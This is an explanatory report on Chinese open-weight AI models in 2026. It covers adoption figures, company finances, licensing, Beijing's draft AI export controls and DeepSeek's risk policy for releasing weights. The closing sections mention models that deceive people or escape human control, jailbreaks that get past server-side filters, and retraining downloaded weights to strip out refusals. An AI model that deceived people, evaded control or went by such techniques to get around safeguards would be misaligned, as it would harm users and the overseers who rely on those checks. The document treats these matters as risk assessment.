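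Licences became looser too. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that after R1, Chinese developers almost treated Apache 2.0 as the default. Apache 2.0, like the MIT licence DeepSeek chose for R1, allows commercial use without payment.

### What the adoption figures count

Alibaba gained the most users by the usual measures. By mid-2025, people had published more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face that were made by training or altering Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 27,000 based on Meta's Llama and 6,000 based on DeepSeek.

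Counting derivatives favours small models because they are easier to retrain. The Qwen model with the most derivatives, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and is older than R1. A hobbyist can retrain it on one graphics card, whereas retraining R1, with 671 billion parameters, takes a cluster. The gap between Qwen and DeepSeek therefore shows that Qwen offers more models of a convenient size, but it is weak evidence of which company's flagship people use more. Many derivatives may also have no users apart from the person who uploaded them.

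Download figures have a different problem, because they count file requests, not people. A server that fetches the same model at every restart can add to the total each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. The published shares are also hard to reconcile. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts all Chinese models at 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in Taipei Times in April 2026, gave Qwen alone more than half of the world's open-model downloads. Qwen's share cannot exceed that of all Chinese models, so the two figures must cover different platforms or periods. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large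 models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The newspaper had already reported that total in July.

OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one API, comes closer to measuring use. Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, and had led the platform for 29 weeks. But OpenRouter covers only customers who buy through an intermediary, and a single trial can move its totals. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it tested the model under a false name on OpenRouter and a coding platform, where the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. OpenRouter's count also includes models with private weights.

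Demanding users clearly trusted Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the American coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. A national AI programme in Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. Under the 2025 licences, however, a company could use the models in these ways without paying the developer.

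### The closed models of spring 2026

Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* grouped these models with others whose weights were private: Tencent's main Hunyuan language models, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two of the world's leading video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0.

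Not all of these were a retreat from openness. ByteDance had never published its best models, and Z.ai withheld one variant but later published the weights of a main model, GLM-5.2. Alibaba and Baidu did change course, since both had previously released flagships. Alibaba kept its next model, Qwen3.7, closed as well. The Strategist counts only Alibaba as having stepped back, but Baidu also kept ERNIE 5.0 closed after releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly.

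ChinaTalk attributed the shift to the companies' need for money. Chinese officials had begun to praise open source in policy documents but had not funded it. Foreign investors were not filling the gap. ChinaTalk estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. It argued that small open models might help a company find customers abroad but would not bring in enough money for data centres that draw a gigawatt of power.

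Alibaba had another reason to keep its flagship model closed, because it runs China's largest cloud business. Anyone could put Qwen's open weights on a competitor's servers and sell access to them, but customers who wanted Qwen3.6-Plus had to get it from Alibaba.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax earned and spent

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have to publish accounts, so readers can check the commercial explanation against them. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, about $105 million, according to China Daily (2026). It lost 4.72 billion yuan, as Mo, Pan and Chen reported for Reuters. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and lost $1.87 billion.

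Those losses overstate how much cash the companies lost, because they include accounting charges for the rising value of investors' stakes. The adjusted losses in the table below exclude these charges, share-based pay, and listing costs. The figures come from Z.ai's and MiniMax's reports, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai (million yuan) | MiniMax (million US dollars) |
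|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 | 117 |
| Revenue a year earlier | 191 | 30 |
| Cost of sales | 702 | 96 |
| Gross profit | 252 | 21 |
| Research and development | 2,131 | 297 |
| Net loss | 2,072 | 358 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,964 | 293 |
| Adjusted net loss a year earlier | 1,752 | 139 |

Z.ai and MiniMax were both growing very fast, but their adjusted losses were growing too. Gross profit, the revenue left after the cost of serving customers, covered 12% of Z.ai's research spending and 7% of MiniMax's. Z.ai ended June with just under 4 billion yuan in cash, enough to cover about a year of adjusted losses at that rate.

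Most of the money seems to go on computing. Z.ai attributes the rise in its cost of sales mainly to fees for computing services, and MiniMax attributes the rise in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training. Neither company gives a total for computing, but staff pay would make up less than a quarter of the research budget at either company even if every employee had worked in research. In the half-year, Z.ai paid its 981 permanent employees 482 million yuan and MiniMax paid its 568 full-time employees $69 million.

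The accounts also show Z.ai's customers moving to the cloud. Installing models on clients' own machines brought in 85% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2025, but a year later cloud services brought in 87%. API revenue rose from 29 million to 825 million yuan. This shift makes keeping weights private more attractive to Z.ai, since any other cloud company can compete for its customers by selling access to a published model.

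But Z.ai achieved this growth while publishing weights. Its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, and it released GLM-5.2 during that period. Customers were evidently willing to pay for a hosted service even when they could have downloaded a model for free. Part of the price rise could reflect a shift towards more expensive models, including the closed GLM-5-Turbo, and the revenue tables do not separate open models from closed ones. The tables are stronger evidence for ChinaTalk's claim that the companies needed money than for its claim that they had to close their models to get it.

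A chip shortage complicates the choice. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that demand for computing exceeded supply from February 2026. A company that cannot serve all its customers gains less by keeping rivals from running its models, because it could not take on the extra business itself. Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted* that this shortage originally led Chinese companies to publish weights, which cloud providers abroad then ran on their own chips. Moonshot ran short of capacity in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 rose so quickly in its first 48 hours that the company stopped accepting new subscribers, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

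### Licences that charge the host

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run it themselves because of the cost. Most people would therefore rent K3 from a cloud provider, so Moonshot wrote its licence to let providers run the model for a fee and to exempt most other users from the fee.

Kimi K2 used the MIT licence with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps a similar rule and adds one for businesses that sell customers direct access to a language model. Such a business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over twelve months.

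The threshold applies to the group's total revenue, not only its revenue from K3. A cloud company with sales of $50 million would need an agreement before it earned anything from the model. A hospital that runs K3 for its own staff would not need one, nor would a software company that builds K3 into one feature of an accounting program. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

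The licence does not set a price. Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would receive up to $4.50 per million. Those talks had produced no agreement, but the company had reportedly signed similar deals with smaller providers. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that on the day the weights came out, OpenRouter already listed seven providers, most of which charged the same as Moonshot.

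MiniMax (2026) was stricter with M2.7. Its licence lets people download and alter the model for non-commercial purposes, but any commercial use requires prior written permission. M2.7 and K3 are both open-weight models, but neither is as free to use as R1.

Charging hosts also gives governments something to regulate. Interconnected points out that an American cloud company could previously download Chinese weights without dealing with the developer, and that a contract with Moonshot gives Washington a transaction to block. Beijing would also have something to regulate, because a revenue-sharing agreement with Amazon would have the foreign recipient and the contract that a free download lacks under China's export rules.

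### The open releases that followed

ChinaTalk wrote in April that even a spectacular release of DeepSeek V4 would not change the business reality for other labs. Several of them still went on to publish their strongest models. By July, DeepSeek's V4 was available at $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Z.ai's open GLM-5.2. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of the infrastructure it had used for training. On 3 August Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in its family, and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

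Moonshot repeated the pattern in the autumn with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the hosted version appeared on 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights twelve days later, so its high ranking had not made it more secretive, at least about weights.

Developers now often sell a model for a week or two before they release its weights. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's weights on the day it launched the model. A twelve-day delay makes Moonshot the only seller while publicity is highest and gives it time to sign agreements with hosting companies, but it is too short to recover the cost of training.

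Some companies also cite safety. Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Z.ai restricts its models' most sensitive cybersecurity abilities to verified researchers, and says outside teams assess each model before it publishes the weights. Both companies withhold an ability but still release the model. Removing the data is the harder of the two methods to undo, because anyone with the weights can try to train away a refusal but would have to teach a missing skill from scratch.

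The table is current as of early December 2026, except for the entries for Baidu, ByteDance and Kuaishou, which date from April. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Lab | Latest flagship | Weights public | Licence | Wait between hosted service and weights | Technical disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Yes | For K3: larger hosts need an agreement | 12 days; 11 for K3 | For K3: technical report and training infrastructure |
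| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Promised for mid-August | — | About a week, as announced | Size, context length, underlying architecture |
| DeepSeek | V4 series | Yes | MIT is its standard licence | — | — |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August) | Yes for GLM-5.2; — for GLM-5.3 | — | — | Blog post on how it builds training tasks |
| MiniMax | M4 (December) | Yes for the smaller M3.1 Flash; — for M4 | For M2.7: commercial use needs permission | — | Size and context length |
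| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | No | None | No release | — |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 (video) | No | None | No release | — |
| Kuaishou | Kling 3.0 (video) | No | None | No release | — |

MiniMax announced M4 with 2.74 trillion parameters, almost as many as K3. Its handling of M4's weights will be a useful test of its openness, because the company is losing money faster than a year ago and has already restricted commercial use of one model. In December, DeepSeek set conditions on releasing the weights of its strongest models.

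### Whether the state asked for the closures

ChinaTalk and Thorbecke both wrote during the spring closures, and neither mentioned an official instruction. ChinaTalk expected Beijing to do very little in response.

The choice of which models to close also suggests a commercial motive. If officials had wanted to keep the most advanced Chinese technology at home, they would have had more reason to stop K3 and DeepSeek V4, which came out a few months later, than GLM-5-Turbo. Video generators would also have been an odd priority for officials, but customers pay for them, and Kuaishou was planning to list its Kling video business by October. The companies that closed their models tended to have a large cloud service or a popular app to sell them through. Moonshot, which had neither on the same scale, published its models.

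The timing also fits a commercial explanation. Z.ai's price per token had risen 83% in 2026 by the beginning of April, according to a JP Morgan analyst quoted by China Daily, so the company was charging more for its models in general when it withheld one of them. Alibaba's continued sale of Qwen3.6-Plus through its cloud is weaker evidence, because a government that wanted to protect weights and methods might have allowed that too.

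Politics may have changed a company's decision in one case, and there it favoured release. In July 2026 Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Alibaba said on 19 July that Qwen3.8 would be open, and according to The Strategist the speech was probably the reason. Competition could explain it equally well, since Moonshot had launched K3 three days earlier and promised to publish the weights. The conference chair's statement left companies room to keep their models closed, since it asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. People's Daily was still celebrating open weights in late November, with K3.1 Pro as its leading example.

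In May 2025, ten months before GLM-5-Turbo, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie wrote in People's Daily that China should treat open and closed source as "two legs", which together would develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security. Tang was interpreting Xi's political doctrine for a Party newspaper, so the article shows that a closed model was already politically acceptable, but not that anyone asked Z.ai to make one.

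The spring closures therefore look like commercial decisions. Officials may still have privately asked for them, since such a request would not appear in a price list or a stock exchange filing. Reports that officials were discussing limits on foreign access with the labs appeared only in July, about three months after Alibaba closed Qwen3.6-Plus and in the same month that it promised to open Qwen3.8.

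## July to November 2026: Beijing drafts export controls on AI models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models. The talks covered models the companies had not yet released. On 16 October two ministries published a draft list of AI technologies that companies could export only with a licence or not at all.

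### The July talks

The closed-door talks began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led them, and the NDRC, the planning agency that had blocked the sale of Manus, took part. Officials discussed both open and closed models. Their options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, which would have been plain state-directed concealment. They had not decided anything, and the only known proposal was unofficial, from a roundtable of legal scholars.

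Press reports in July also mentioned the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. China already punishes people who disclose state secrets, so this would most affect employees of private laboratories whose work is not classified. Another idea was to limit who may fund AI companies, much as Zhejiang officials had reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors in 2025. The October announcement includes neither idea, though it does cover deals that put Chinese technology under foreign control.

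Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had shown how much AI could help people attack computer systems. This alarmed Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would give the state reasons for secrecy that R1 did not. Publishing its weights would help foreign companies repair flaws that Chinese agencies wanted to exploit and give criminals a tool to use against Chinese targets.

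Chinese state media later supported part of this account. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an outlet affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that government departments began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions said the AI entries had changed from a version a few months earlier and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The July meetings were therefore probably part of the consultation on this draft. It is not known which entries the companies managed to change.

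### Xi's speech on openness and control

On 17 July, while officials were considering these limits, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he praised open source and openness but also called for AI to be kept under control. That day the NDRC and other departments published an action plan for international cooperation on AI, whose aims include sharing in an open-source ecosystem, according to 新京报's *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (2026). The NDRC was also taking part in the private talks about restricting some models.

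The two positions are compatible if officials want most models to circulate and only the strongest to need permission. The commerce ministry gave both as reasons for its October draft, saying it wanted to keep AI "safe and controllable" and to encourage open source and international cooperation. Xi's speech therefore made a general ban on open weights unlikely, but he did not promise that companies could publish every future model.

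### What Announcement No. 48 would control

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding forty technologies to the export catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) groups the AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Ministry of Commerce invited comments until 15 November.

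In the ministry's Q&A that day, a spokesperson said fourteen of the forty technologies would go on the prohibited list and twenty-six on the restricted list. Those totals cover all three fields, so they do not show how many AI technologies would be prohibited.

An annex gives the technical details. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates its main AI entries, and 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, goes through them at greater length. With the ministry's own examples, they give this picture:

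| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Trained on "important data" and then offered as a service, or past any of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that meet technical thresholds, such as 60 working at once |
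| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Chips | — | Design of advanced AI processors and memory, for example at 14 nanometres or below |
| Computing clusters | — | Technology for linking and managing more than 10,000 accelerator chips |

The data entries apply to a model of any size. China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. "Important data" is a lower category, which government departments and regions define for their own fields. A small model trained on a ministry's records could therefore face stricter rules than a large one trained on web pages. Outsiders could seldom tell which rule applied, because Chinese developers publish little about their training data.

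The agent thresholds are more detailed. According to 荣, an agent system would be restricted if it passed any one of three tests:

- It can break a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the steps.
- It can run at least 60 agents at once, finish within twice the time a single agent needs, and reach 85% agreement among them.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeed equally often when a task needs three or more kinds of tool together.

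Such percentages depend heavily on the tasks. The same agent might complete 95% of simple office chores and 60% of difficult programming jobs, so a company could get either result by choosing its test. 荣 expects the rules to affect office and productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if the companies transfer or install them abroad. Separate conditions cover systems that make decisions in real time and beat 90% of people at standard games. Systems like those game companies have built to play StarCraft II could meet these conditions.

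The two hacking entries are the closest to the worries about Mythos, but they are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because a model that can find a flaw in a program can often also write code to exploit it. If officials interpret the prohibited entry broadly, a general model with strong hacking skills could not be exported from China, whatever its size. A narrow interpretation would cover only tools built for attack. The spokesperson described technology that could attack critical infrastructure or get around national defences, which fits purpose-built tools better but does not rule out the broad interpretation.

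This uncertainty may already matter to developers. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared and removed hacking data before it released the weights. The company presented the removal as a safety measure, and it may have been one, but it would also have made the model easier to export under the draft.

### Three thresholds for large models

A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of these tests:

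1. Its developer used at least $10^{26}$ operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its ability has reached a "globally leading level". A note in the annex defines this as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure, $10^{26}$ operations, also appeared in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least that much computation. The framework exempted models with public weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

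Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. For each token in the training text, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. The total is therefore about six operations per active parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D$$

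Here $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about $6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 34 times below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, would have taken about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ if it had been trained on as many tokens as V3, which is about a third of the threshold.

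DeepSeek needed 2.664 million chip hours to pre-train V3. Reaching $10^{26}$, about thirty times as much training, would take 81 million chip hours at the same efficiency. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800 chips would need about four and a half years. A cluster of 10,000 such chips, the size at which the draft begins to restrict cluster technology, would need about eleven months. Newer chips would shorten these times.

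The second test is easier to apply, because anyone can count the parameters of a published model. It also affects Chinese developers more, because they mostly use mixture-of-experts designs, which add many parameters without adding much computation per token.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well past the 2 trillion limit, but it may still be far below the compute threshold. It was the largest open model in the world when Moonshot launched it in July, according to People's Daily. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters as V3, about 5.5%, it uses roughly 154 billion for each token. It would then have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{26}$ operations, seven times as many as V3. With 30 trillion tokens, the total would be about $2.8 \times 10^{25}$. These figures are rough because K3's true share could be higher or lower, and they leave out the computation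 used in reinforcement learning.

Whether K3 meets the third test depends on the date and the evaluation used. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, would have met it in October, when it came second on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 fits the definition of a restricted model either way, because it meets another test and one is enough. However, the ministry excludes technology that is already public, and Moonshot had published K3's weights in July.

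| Model | Parameters | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | Below the compute and size thresholds; long since overtaken in ability; already public |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Restricted by its top-ten rank, but already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Restricted by size, but open according to 荣 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Restricted by size, but already public |
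| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Restricted by size; closed, so the exclusion for public technology does not apply |

The table mostly follows 荣, who applied the tests to the last four models in October. The figure for Qwen comes from 网易智能's *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (2026). The ministry has not named any model.

Unlike the other tests, the third has a threshold that moves, because it is based on rank. It always covers a few leading models, however strong or weak the rest are, and would include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the size limit does not cover. The limit of 2 trillion parameters will cover more models each year unless the ministries raise it, though the ministry says it will remove outdated technology from the list.

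The ranking test also gives companies that want to avoid dealing with officials a reason to delay releasing a model until it is no longer among the best. A model ranked ninth would need a licence, but if two stronger models appeared, it would drop to eleventh, and its developer could then release it without a licence as long as it met neither of the other tests. The ministries would also have to decide which evaluations count as mainstream, since the same model can rank fifth in programming and fifteenth in general knowledge.

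### Access through an API and other exclusions

The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology leaves China. Selling access to a model does not count as such a transfer. Companies could, without an export licence, offer even restricted models to foreigners through an API, website, app or rented software, and put lightweight versions on people's devices.

ERNIE 5.0, the large closed model in the table, shows where the lines fall. Suppose that Baidu wants customers abroad:

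- If foreign companies send their questions to Baidu's servers in China through an API, Baidu needs no export licence.
- If Baidu copies the model to its own cloud servers in Singapore, it exports technology, but it could use an automatic licence because it keeps control of the copy.
- If it installs the model on the servers of a bank in Saudi Arabia, it would need an ordinary licence, with the two stages of approval that the existing rules require.
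- If it sells the technology or licenses it to a foreign company, it would also need an ordinary licence.

The ministry lists five other activities that could get automatic licences or similar help: releasing AI technology as open source, building and running a company's own computing centres abroad, having chips made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Most of these exporters could go ahead as soon as they reported the activity. The ministry promises further help for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes.

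Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with American policy, which it accuses of sorting countries into camps. The ministry likewise says the revision does not target any country. That is true of the thresholds, but the extra help for the organisation's members would give some countries easier access than others.

The API exclusion greatly weakens the idea officials discussed in July. Foreigners could keep using the strongest Chinese models, and developers could keep earning money from them. Officials would control who holds a copy of a restricted model, which matters for preventing misuse as well as protecting know-how. A company can monitor its API customers and cut them off, but it cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

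A foreign company could also obtain know-how through API access by distilling a Chinese model, much as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The draft seems to focus more on complete copies of models and the methods behind them than on what a rival could learn from the models' answers.

The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when describing the exclusion for API access, so it is unclear whether a company could sell foreigners API access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data.

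### The registration duty

The thresholds are only proposals, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, anyone who exports a technology listed in the annex must first register the export on the commerce ministry's online system. Exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology is listed. They must also register exports already under way, as Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

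The duty to register applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad or authorises its use there, when the technology's owner or controller passes into foreign hands, and in any other case where the ministry tells a company to register. To register, the exporter gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

The announcement requires companies to register, not to obtain a licence, and describes no approval step. Registration gives officials information about what companies plan to send abroad, which could help them decide where to set the final thresholds. The fourth situation lets the ministry extend the duty to register to new cases by notice, without amending the announcement.

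The third resembles the sale of Manus to Meta, which officials had to undo with foreign investment rules. 荣 thinks the case pushed the government to turn its response into general rules. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, new State Council rules on outbound investment have also applied the export catalogue since 1 July 2026 to technology that leaves China as part of an investment. A company in Manus's position today could face the outbound investment rules when it moved its technology to Singapore and, if its agents met the thresholds, the registration duty when a foreign buyer took control.

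Companies soon used the new system. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed registration for the open release and overseas licensing of certain recently released and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian reported the same day that DeepSeek had also registered, and that both companies had then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Neither account mentions an objection from officials, and the whole process took a week at most.

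This is good evidence that registration did not block these releases, though both accounts come from parties with a reason to play down any trouble. The companies also registered in the first week, when officials wanted to reassure the industry. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after the hosted version. The gap had been eleven days for K3, before the duty existed, so whatever Moonshot had to do under the new rules caused little or no delay.

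### Whether a first release of weights is an export

The exclusion for public technology covers K3, whose weights anyone could download before the announcement. It may not cover the next model, because its weights will be private until release. Developers who plan to publish a model above the thresholds therefore need to know whether publishing counts as an export.

The ministry's wording suggests that an open-source release counts as an export. In its questions and answers, the ministry lists open-source release among the situations in which "technology exports" qualify for automatic licensing. Xinhua repeated this wording. If a release were not an export, it would need no licence. The ministry deals separately with technology that has "already" entered the public domain, which it would leave outside the controls.

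Two outlets interpret the draft as covering new open releases. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business publication Caixin (财新网), says that past open releases are outside the rules and that future ones can receive automatic licences. Token Runner states that new open-source releases are not exempt. The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax fit this interpretation, since both covered open releases, although a cautious company might register without being sure that it had to.

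The main argument against covering open releases is that the older rules assume a foreign recipient and a contract, and a developer that posts weights online has neither. But the announcement also covers authorising people abroad to use Chinese technology, which an open licence such as MIT does for everyone. It is therefore hard to argue that a release falls outside the rules merely because nobody signs a contract.

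Treating the first release as an export also stops companies from avoiding the restrictions on weights by putting them online. If publishing a model exempted it, the ministries could control a private sale to one foreign customer but not a free release to everyone. An automatic licence avoids that result and still lets nearly all releases go ahead.

荣 puts less weight on this distinction and expects fully open models to escape any real restriction. That is probably right in practice if officials grant automatic licences as quickly as they promise. The legal difference would matter when officials object to a particular model, because a licensing duty would let them delay or refuse the licence instead of having to use some other law or an informal request. The ministry left room for this by saying that exporters could "basically" proceed as soon as they reported. A refusal could give outsiders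 better evidence of state-directed concealment than an unexplained silence, but only if the company or the ministry made it public.

Simplified licensing would not help with prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, one of the lawyers who discussed the draft with officials, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted items but cannot export prohibited ones. For example, a developer could not publish the weights of a model trained on core data, even for free. If officials applied the malicious-code entry to general models, developers also could not publish a model with Mythos's hacking skills. That would change Chinese open release much more than any of the three thresholds.

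The meaning of "public domain" is also unsettled. In copyright law it usually describes work that nobody owns, but Moonshot and DeepSeek still own the models they publish. The ministry seems to mean technology that the public can obtain. Under that definition K3 is public, although Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement. A stricter official could argue that such an agreement with Amazon or Microsoft newly authorises overseas use and needs its own licence. MiniMax may have decided to register overseas licensing as well as open release because of this concern, since its licence for M2.7 requires commercial users to get permission.

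The draft may also restrict research papers, because it covers the core technology of large models, which could include training methods as well as weights. The controls do not cover methods that researchers have already published, but the ministry's list of activities that qualify for automatic licensing mentions open-source release and not academic publication. Read literally, the list could make it simpler to release the weights of a restricted model than to publish a paper explaining how to train it. The ministry probably did not intend that, since it lists papers alongside open source as ways for technology to become public. Until it clarifies the point, a cautious company might release a model with a shorter technical report.

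Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on 28 October, and none is known to have appeared since the consultation ended on 15 November. So as of early December, exporters had to register technologies on the draft list but did not yet need the new licences. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies in late October mainly wanted to know whether clearer instructions on applying the draft would follow.

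## December 2026: DeepSeek sets conditions for releasing its strongest weights

On 3 December 2026, while Chinese companies were still waiting for the final export catalogue, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale. DeepSeek repeats its commitment to open weights but says it will keep the weights of its most capable models private unless it can show that the risk is low enough. When Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the company would not change to closed source, he attached no such condition.

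### Four risks and two ways to release a model

DeepSeek tests its models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its open weights separately, so a model may be available through the website and API but not for download. Separate approval matters because DeepSeek can run guardrails, such as filters on questions and answers, on its own servers. People who downloaded R1, for example, did not get the filter that stopped most jailbreaks on the hosted service.

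In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example that a model able to deceive people may have no tendency to do so. The lack of a tendency is less reassuring when the weights are open, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to behave differently.

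Before an open release, DeepSeek also tests the candidate model without the server-side guardrails. Zhidongxi lists this test only among the conditions for the middle of three risk tiers, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 刘 both describe it as applying to every candidate. A harder test would be to retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as an attacker might.

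### What each tier requires

DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, and assigns it a tier in each risk area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a completed test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
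| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. In the analysis, its staff estimate how much risk would remain after the safeguards and compare it with that line. They record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the model adds to the existing danger, and how such additions accumulate. For an L3 model, they must find a margin between the remaining risk and the red line and document it.

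For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training text is one, since it affects the weights themselves.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. The committee separates roles less strictly, since people who build and sell the models help decide whether to publish them.

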